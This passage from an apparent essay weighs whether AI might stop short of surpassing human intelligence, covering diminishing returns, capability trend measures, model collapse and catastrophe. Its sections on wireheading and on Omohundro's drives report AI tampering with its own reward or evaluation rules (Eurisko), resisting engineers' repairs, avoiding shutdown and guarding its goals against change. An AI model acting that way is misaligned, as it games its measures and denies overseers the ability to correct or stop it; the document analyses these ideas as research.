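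Walsh argued that an AI might improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount. Yampolskiy answers with the second series, and adds that an AI's discoveries could become more valuable as it improves, in which case returns might not diminish at all. The second series shows that Walsh's conclusion doesn't follow from diminishing returns alone, but it isn't evidence that AI research resembles that series more than the first. In earlier work, Yampolskiy himself expected gains to become smaller and rarer once the easy ones were gone.

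The philosopher David Thorstad makes a fuller case from diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the prediction of an intelligence explosion. He thinks such a prediction needs very strong evidence, because growth that fast rarely lasts.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

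Computer chips are the case closest to AI. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they found that the law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept putting more effort into research. By the end, each doubling took about eighteen times as much effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

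He also argues from bottlenecks, physics and the diminishing returns of computing power. If AI made nine-tenths of a research process instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chip-makers already have trouble with overheating, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance.

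These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but they do much less to show that AI will stop at the human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also allows that falling research productivity may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Surpassing the best humans might need no more than that. Linear gains are enough to pass any fixed level if they continue, and in chess they did. (As with Ord's point about Elo ratings, whether the gains in chess count as linear also depends on the scale.)

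The chip figures can also support the case against a ceiling. Research effort increased eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chips went through about twenty doublings. If the researchers had been programs that ran faster on each new chip, their capacity would have grown about a millionfold, far more than the eighteenfold increase needed. They would still have had to wait for factories and experiments. But improving software needs no new factories, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated research on software could overcome diminishing returns.

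Ord explains a model that economists use for this question. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of computers can run. Then

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers add to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so progress accelerates. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 percent.

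In this model, A eventually passes every level, even when progress keeps slowing. The formula guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that AI will do the same. Ord notes that more flexible equations can easily have a ceiling, so the model is useful for comparing speeds but not for determining whether growth will stop.

### Two measures of the overall trend

A single test stops being useful once models can answer all its questions, so researchers have looked for scales that cover many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests so that models that took different tests can be compared. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, its o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21, whereas gains should shrink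 as AI approaches a ceiling.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. To compare weak and strong models on one scale, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from ones that take a software developer a few seconds to ones that take an expert eight hours. It assumed that tasks that take people longer are harder. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released 29 months later in August 2025, had a horizon of about 214 minutes. That sixtyfold increase is a doubling about every five months. METR later corrected the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which makes little difference to the trend.

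The ECI rises in a nearly straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially, but they may describe the same progress. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a gain of five points on the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Neither measure shows any sign of a ceiling yet.

METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so METR can't reliably measure longer time horizons. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system did the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. The system might still learn slowly, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity.

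Naam thinks such measures make AI look more capable than it is at real research. OpenAI has published data on how often its models complete the company's own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score that it should be that reliable on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

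Naam also estimates that the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites an Anthropic chart showing that Claude, the company's AI, collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none autonomously. These numbers are evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion. They are weaker evidence for a ceiling, since seven months is a short time and the companies' models were still improving on other measures. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

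Six weeks after his essay, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on interviews and confidential data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, mainly by assisting human researchers.

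This seems to contradict Naam, who saw no acceleration, but he had only public data. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

The public can't check most of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the acceleration might help others go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

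METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they answered quickly and informally. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

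Progress can also speed up while returns diminish. Noahpinion describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of progress had become more expensive. Progress can continue at this pace as long as spending grows fast enough. If the money runs out, progress may level off far below any ceiling on intelligence.

### Why early growth does not reveal the plateau

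Growth that ends at a ceiling can look almost exactly like growth that continues. The simplest example is logistic growth, which Ord uses to describe how an exponential process slows down. If A is a system's ability and K is the ceiling, then

rate of change of A = kA − kA²/K

The first term alone would give exponential growth. The second term is tiny while A is far below K and cancels the first when A reaches K.

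Suppose the best humans have an ability of 100 and AI starts at 1, with k set so that AI's ability initially doubles about once a year. One curve has a ceiling of 100, the human level, and the other has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling at 100 | Ceiling at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 7.99 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 126 |
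| 10 | 91.2 | 929 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 7,662 |

After three years, the curves differ by about 6 percent. If the measurements could be wrong by 10 percent, nobody could tell whether AI was on the curve where it surpasses people within seven years or the one where it never does.

Later data are more informative about a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that a system has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10 percent slower than at the start, which is easy to miss, but at half the ceiling it is 50 percent slower. So if AI has reached the human level in some field and is still improving at close to its original rate, a logistic ceiling in that field must be well above the human level. This is the best argument from measured progress against a low ceiling in fields where machines already match people.

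The argument assumes that growth slows gradually, but Ord points out that the slowing term could take many other forms, including one that stays negligible for longer. For example, if growth slowed in proportion to the fourth power of the share of the ceiling reached, it would be only about 6 percent slower at half the ceiling than at the start, and a plateau could arrive with very little warning. The argument also depends on the choice of scale.

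World population shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to historical population figures. It matched the past well and implied that population would become infinite in 2026. But growth slowed soon afterwards, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. No one could have predicted that number from the shape of the curve up to 1960.

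We can't locate the plateau from accelerating progress either. Ord suggests that AI might go through several phases of growth. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time to build the next, so growth speeds up. But some steps will always take a minimum amount of time. A system may be able to rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, while training a new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips takes decades. Once the time between generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than in the first phase. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off only after that.

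If METR is right about Anthropic, AI may have entered the phase in which growth speeds up. The length of that phase depends mainly on how far developers can shorten the time between generations. Even an accurate measurement of that length would give almost no information about the height of the plateau, which depends on other factors, such as how much room for improvement remains or whether systems become too large and complicated to improve further.

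## How an AI could ruin its own workings as it grows more capable

AI might also stop improving because it damages its own goals, code or training data.

Self-inflicted damage could keep AI from surpassing human intelligence only if three conditions hold. First, failure must become more likely as AI grows more capable, and nearly certain before AI overtakes the best humans, because a system that broke down later would already have surpassed them. Second, the failure must disable the system or stop it from improving. An AI that competently pursues the wrong goals may be dangerous, but its abilities haven't hit a limit. Third, the failure must affect every line of development, including different designs and later attempts by people who know what went wrong before.

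Suppose twenty companies are developing advanced AI, and each has a 90 percent chance of building a system that ruins itself. If the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is about 12 percent. Even if each company's risk is 99 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. Real companies use similar methods, so one flaw could affect them all, but they can also learn from one another's failures and try again.

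### Wireheading

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed it continually, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and ignored food and water until they died. An AI does something similar, called wireheading, if it obtains its reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure.

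Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes Eurisko, an early AI program that stopped working after it changed its own rules for judging its work. Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. He would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved the problem by moving the code that judged results to where Eurisko couldn't change it.

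In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider which kinds of agent would wirehead if they were as intelligent as AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They give each agent a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it alter its observations before receiving them. An agent that seeks reward sets the reward to its maximum. An agent with a goal shows itself observations in which it has achieved the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its observations gives itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world.

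The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be sure that it has such a box to try using it. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is about 67 percent if r is 0.5 and about 91 percent if r is 0.9. It rises with r because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the box.

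The program *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the same behaviour in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent change its sensors so that every reward becomes about 10^16, far more than it could earn by following the rules. More capable agents should be better at finding such shortcuts, so agents that care only about reward probably become more likely to wirehead as they grow more capable.

But this may not disable an AI. The rats died because they stopped eating, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world. Ring and Orseau also consider a case where something in the world can alter the agent's program. The agent then receives full reward only as long as its program stays intact, so under their assumptions its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It would have to guard against power cuts, rivals and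 engineers who wanted to repair it. Yampolskiy's survey includes the possibility that a machine might kill people to protect its reward, or turn more and more matter into memory to store a larger reward. Such a machine would be very active and might have to outwit people to succeed.

Other wireheading agents could become idle. If achieving its goal counts only once, an agent has nothing left to do after faking success. Even one that stayed active might stop improving itself, because an agent that tries to keep its program intact has a reason not to rewrite it. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments a survival-seeking agent would also stop exploring, because exploring could get its program changed. Wireheading could therefore stop recursive self-improvement in such an agent, but human engineers would have no use for a machine that did no work, so they could build a different one instead.

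Whether an AI wireheads depends on its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with a counter for the games it has won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can simply increase the number, but if its goal is to win games, changing the counter achieves nothing, and a robot that understands this will leave it alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies this idea to agents that learn about the world. The agent judges outcomes by its model of the world instead of by its raw observations, so it gains nothing by deceiving its own senses. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly distinguishes the reward an agent observes, which it can fake, from the true reward behind it.

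Yampolskiy doubts that these ideas are enough and considers the problem unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of capability. Defining "cure this patient" as a fact about the world is much harder than defining "win this game". But he also suggests in his survey that machines that don't wirehead would outcompete those that do, since wireheaders would stagnate. He expects this competition to work up to about the human level, though a superintelligence might have no competitors. If he is right, competition would favour machines that don't wirehead for most of AI's path to surpassing people.

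### Agents that prefer to die

AIXI's mathematics allows for an agent that would rather not exist. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as explanations of its world never produce another observation, and AIXI can't identify all of them, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no more observations takes no more actions.

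AIXI adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and it receives none after death, so death has a value of zero. AIXI therefore prefers death when it expects the rewards for living to add up to less than zero. Suppose an agent can either live for ten more steps or die at once. If each step brings a reward of 0.1, living is worth 1, so the agent prefers to live. If someone subtracts 0.2 from every reward, each step brings −0.1 and living is worth −1, so the agent prefers to die.

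| Rewards | Value of living ten steps | Value of dying now |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 per step | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 per step | −1 | 0 |
| −0.1 per step alive, −0.2 per step dead | −1 | −2 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which choice is best. It does here because the value of death stays at zero. In the last row, the programmer also subtracts 0.2 for each of the ten steps the agent would have spent dead, and the agent again prefers to live. Martin and colleagues prove that when rewards can't be negative, an agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death whenever it can get any reward by living. They also prove that such an agent chooses certain death whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

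An agent with negative rewards might keep running for a long time only because it couldn't find a way to destroy itself. Once it became capable enough to find one, it would destroy itself. This mechanism fits the idea of self-destruction through intelligence better than any other. Martin and colleagues suggest that developers could use it for safety by designing an AI that would destroy itself on reaching a certain level of competence instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

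A developer can easily remove this mechanism, though, by adding a constant to the rewards. It would stop AI everywhere only if all developers built their systems this way and never changed them. Martin and colleagues also point out that no computer can run the agents in their proofs, and that real agents may behave differently.

Their paper describes a second danger, which comes from experience. Suppose AIXI starts out thinking that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of death at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is about 12 percent, so if AIXI survives that long, it lowers its probability of being in that world from 50 to about 11 percent. It does this even if the world is dangerous, because only its own death could reveal the danger, and it can't learn from that. Over time, its estimate of the risk on the course it is taking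 falls to zero, though it may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it never jumps. A long-lived AI could become reckless in this way. In practice, an AI could learn from what happened to other systems, and its developers could learn from what happened to it.

### Whether intelligence undermines purpose

A more philosophical argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see no point in going on:

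1. A sufficiently intelligent mind will examine its own goals.
2. It will find no objective reason to pursue them.
3. A mind that finds no objective reason to pursue its goals will stop pursuing them.
4. Therefore sufficiently intelligent minds will stop doing anything.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which conflicts with this conclusion. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An AI that makes paperclips can get better at working out which actions would produce the most paperclips without ever asking why paperclips matter.

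One reason to accept Bostrom's thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If beliefs alone can't create a desire, it seems unlikely that believing a goal is pointless would be enough to remove one. Bostrom adds that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. The third premise also has a problem, since a mind that found no reason to do anything would have no reason to switch itself off.

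Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that every real AI will keep its goals. For example, he says an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI that fully understood its own design might decide that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. But the argument from loss of purpose works only if every sufficiently intelligent mind gives up. If even one kind of mind can be highly intelligent and keep its goals, developers can try to build that kind. Training would probably help, because it changes models to get higher scores, and a model that gives up gets low ones.

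Chatbots have sometimes produced text that looks like despair. In August 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted conversations in which it failed to fix some code and then repeatedly called itself a disgrace. A Google product manager said this was a looping bug that the company was working to fix. This is plausible because a language model continues whatever text it already has, and a few self-critical sentences make another one more likely. Gemini kept working for other users. Eurisko's shutdown was a more serious failure, but it also came from a fault that the programmer could fix.

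### Why capable agents would protect themselves

Omohundro's best-known argument implies that self-destruction should become less likely as AI grows more capable. In its shortest version, which Omohundro (2016) gives in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. More generally:

1. A capable agent chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goal.
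2. For almost any goal, it will achieve less if it stops working or acquires a different goal.
3. Therefore it will try to keep working and to keep its goal.

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious change makes it want to burn them. The change is a disaster by the agent's original goal, so a capable agent would try to prevent it. He expects self-improving systems to study their own workings in detail before changing them, because a mistake could affect everything they do afterwards.

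Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals matters even more than survival, because a program can copy itself. An AI might delete itself after building a better successor with the same goals. This kind of self-destruction would speed up AI progress rather than stop it.

Both writers allow for exceptions. An AI might delete a part of its goals that took up a lot of memory and was unlikely to matter. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, and let others see this, to deter attacks. Neither change would disable it. Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards is a more serious exception, because dying is the best way for it to achieve its goal.

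The blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of existing chess programs, which don't represent an off switch and so can't try to avoid one. But an AI that outperformed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would have to be able to predict what would happen if someone turned it off. The objection therefore applies mainly to narrow systems, which also have no reason to destroy themselves.

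Omohundro's argument is about what an AI would try to do, but an AI that tries to protect itself can still make a fatal mistake.

### Errors in self-modification

An AI that improves itself must change its own workings many times, and each change could go wrong. If each change has a 99 percent chance of being sound, the chance that a hundred in a row are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the chance for a thousand in a row is about 1 in 23,000.

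Yampolskiy uses this kind of reasoning against an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill them. Yudkowsky concludes that rational agents normally change themselves only in ways that preserve their goals. Yampolskiy replies that someone who finds a pill in real life doesn't know what it does. He says that predicting the effects of such changes with 99 percent accuracy would be superhuman, but that a machine with that accuracy making trillions of decisions a second would still go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

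However, the AI would choose to rewrite itself in very few of those decisions. It can also test a rewrite on a copy of itself first, which Gandhi couldn't do with the pill. If tests catch 95 percent of the bad rewrites, only about 1 rewrite in 2,000 is bad and gets through, and the chance of completing a hundred rewrites without adopting a bad one rises to about 95 percent.

Developers can still undo a bad rewrite that passes the tests if an earlier version survives, and they can keep old versions on machines that the AI can't alter. If a fault appears only after twenty more versions, they may have to redo the work on all twenty, which would delay them. The damage would be permanent only if the fault destroyed every working copy or stayed hidden until nobody was able or willing to restore an earlier version.

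The risk may also change as AI improves. Suppose the chance of a fatal error is 1 percent for the first rewrite and halves with each one after that. The chances add up to no more than 2 percent, so the AI has at least a 98 percent chance of never making a fatal error. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of 1 percent and so on, a fatal error is certain eventually, but the AI would still have about an 87 percent chance of avoiding one through a million rewrites. More capable systems may also be more complicated, and the risk will rise if the difficulty of checking them grows faster than the checks improve.

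An AI's checks on itself are less reliable than outside tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes language models that stop improving their own text after a few rounds, or fail to correct a mistake even when someone shows them where it is. Sometimes a model reinforces a false belief by reflecting on its answer. These weaknesses suggest that a model left to improve itself would level off, which is a much milder failure than self-destruction.

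Small changes in an AI's goals may be the hardest errors to detect, because a system with altered goals can still do well on every test of ability. For the same reason, such errors are unlikely to keep AI below the human level, but they could produce a very capable machine with the wrong goals.

### Model collapse

Even AI systems without goals can undergo model collapse, in which models get worse over successive generations because each one learns from the output of earlier ones. Human writing is limited and the web contains more and more AI-generated text, so later models could degrade this way without anyone intending it.

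When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare information disappears first. Suppose a model states a fact in 2 of every 1,000 sentences on average. The next model learns from 1,000 of its sentences and repeats the fact as often as it appears in that sample. There is about a 14 percent chance that the sample doesn't contain the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 54 percent by the fifth generation and about 71 percent by the tenth.

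In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training language models on text generated by earlier models. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue short passages from them, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next word as hard to predict, so lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the originals, the models became only slightly worse. Even 28 was much better than OPT-125m's score of 115 before any training on the articles.

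In most early experiments on model collapse, each model's output replaced the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error increased in each generation when the data was replaced, but the error stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. Models that generated the shapes of molecules showed a similar difference. For one kind of image model, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

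A simplified mathematical model helps explain the difference. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows steadily. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n, so its random errors have 1/n of their usual effect. That generation therefore adds at most 1/n² of the first generation's squared error, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that first error. Part of the benefit comes from having more data, but if the growing dataset contains only the latest model's output, each generation adds 1/n of the first generation's squared error, and the total grows slowly without limit.

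| Generations | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing dataset | Accumulated (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Later studies disagree about how far this protection extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persisted in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, drifted further from the original data each round when only 10 percent of the training data was fresh. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, and even a small share can cause it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that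 accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that whether synthetic data lead to collapse depends on whether they come from unstable sources.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error hadn't kept growing. By some definitions, a model has collapsed if it is significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. AI could then "collapse" in every generation and still get better each year because of more computing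 power and better algorithms. The damage would have to outweigh those improvements to stop AI from surpassing people.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider that unlikely. They calculate how long total collapse, where a model can produce only one output, would take in a simple case where each generation trains only on the previous one's output. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For example, if each generation learns the odds of a coin from 100 tosses simulated by the one before, it takes about 139 generations on average to go from a fair coin to one that always lands the same way. Real public text totals about a quadrillion words or parts of words and is very varied, so they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

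They do expect models to lose some rare data, which would happen much sooner. This could matter for surpassing human intelligence, because the best specialists know many things that seldom appear in print. A model that lost such knowledge might do well on common tasks but fall short of the best humans in many fields. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, but argues that using a variety of models reduces the problem.

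Developers also have ways to protect rare knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies have large collections of human writing from before AI text became common. They can keep training on these, filter out poor synthetic text, and collect new data from people and experiments. Standard tests might miss the loss of rare facts, so a company could train several generations of models before noticing. But it could then return to the last good model and its data, since training a new model doesn't erase the old one.

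## How AI could end its own development through the harm it does

A company can go back to an earlier model only if it still has computers to run it on and people who want to continue. So AI could also end its own development by destroying something that development depends on, or by doing so much harm that people decide to halt it.

### Prinz's argument and Chalmers's reply

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argues that humanity is likely to perish before it builds a superintelligence, whether or not Chalmers's reasoning is correct. If it is correct, Prinz combines it with Bostrom's simulation argument, roughly as follows:

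1. Civilisations like ours usually go on to build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligent beings run many simulations of worlds with people in them, so simulated people far outnumber all others, and we are probably simulated.
3. The beings who run our simulation would see a superintelligence inside it as a threat, so they will probably destroy us before we build one.
4. Therefore we will probably never build one.

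Prinz thinks that even if Chalmers's reasoning is wrong, people may destroy themselves first in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. According to Awret, Prinz adds that we have nothing to worry about.

Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but doubts the third premise. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, leave them unobserved, and collect the statistics at the end. A simulated world is most dangerous to its creators when they are watching it, because that gives its inhabitants a chance to influence them. If creators watch one simulation in a thousand, and all the simulations have equal populations, a simulated person has only a 0.1 percent chance of living in a watched one. Creators who want to study how superintelligence arises would also have to let a simulation run until it did. Besides, the first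 premise implies that other beings have already built machines more intelligent than themselves, so the argument could show at most that we won't do the same.

Chalmers says only "perhaps so, perhaps not" about Prinz's ordinary causes, because he is content with a conclusion that holds if there are no defeaters. That is a fair defence of his argument, but predicting what will happen also requires knowing how likely the defeaters are, which depends on how long AI takes to surpass people. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends technological civilisation is 1 percent a year. The total risk is about 95 percent over 300 years, which is within the time Chalmers allows, but about 18 percent over 20 years. The sooner AI can surpass people, the less likely the ordinary causes are to prevent it, unless AI itself makes those causes more likely.

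AI might end its own development by contributing to more dangerous weapons. Existing weapons are already dangerous, and *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make them more devastating and easier to use effectively. An AI that excelled in one branch of science might be able to contribute to those breakthroughs, even if it were not better than people at everything.

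### Catastrophes that come too late

Many warnings about AI concern machines that have already surpassed human intelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who puts the chance of people losing control well above 50 percent if companies race without restriction to build billions of superintelligent robots. A catastrophe caused by such robots might end their development, but only after they had surpassed human intelligence.

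Harm done by AI could stop it from surpassing human intelligence only if AI became capable of enormous harm while the best people were still better than it at many things. The harm could come from an accident or from people using AI as a weapon. AI may pass through this stage quickly, or stay in it for a long time if it keeps improving in a few dangerous fields but remains poor in others.

During this stage, AI would still need people to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. If it wiped people out, it would soon stop working too. Omohundro's argument about self-protection implies that an AI that could foresee this would have a reason not to do it. An AI that couldn't foresee it might wipe people out by mistake, and a person who used AI to make a weapon might not care that the AI would stop working.

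### How much damage would be permanent

Genewein and colleagues attribute the roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power to three factors. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. The first factor depends on chip plants, the second on investors and a working economy, and the third on skilled researchers.

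A disaster that stopped one source of AI progress would leave the others. If chips stopped improving and companies could only maintain the hardware they had, better algorithms would still triple effective computing power every year. If no chip plants remained, that growth would last only until the existing chips wore out. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, so a war or an attack on a few sites could do a lot of damage. But countries that lost their supply would have a strong reason to build new chip plants, which would take years rather than centuries.

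Lost skills can take longer to replace, because engineers don't write down everything they know. Around 2000, the United States wanted to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, but few of the people who had made it remained, and it took years to relearn how. A similar loss of skills across the whole chip industry would be far worse, though the survivors would know that advanced chips were possible and would have old ones to study.

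Bostrom's *Existential Risks* separates "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which wipe out their victims or cripple them irreversibly. A nuclear war might kill most of humanity and still be endurable. Soot from burning cities could make farming impossible across much of the world for years, and billions would starve, but scattered groups might survive. If 10,000 people were left and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 13,600 years. Either recovery would delay superintelligence far beyond the few centuries Chalmers expects it to take without a catastrophe, but our species has existed for much longer than either and could eventually try again.

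A disaster that people survived might still end AI development permanently. Earlier generations would have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil, and nobody knows whether a society could industrialise without it. The survivors would have scrap metal, rivers to power generators and perhaps some of our books, so it seems premature to assume that they couldn't. They might also recover, build the same dangerous technology and destroy their civilisation again, but this would prevent AI from surpassing people only if it happened after every recovery.

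Human extinction is the clearest way AI could permanently end its own development, provided that the machines left behind can't maintain themselves. It is also harder to cause than a collapse. Natural pandemics usually spare some people who are resistant, and a disease that kills very quickly has less time to spread. An engineered disease might not have these limitations, but it would still have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines.

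### The pauses of 2026

AI could stop its own development with much less damage if its accidents persuaded people to give it up. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater. The events of 2026 provide some evidence about how companies react to accidents.

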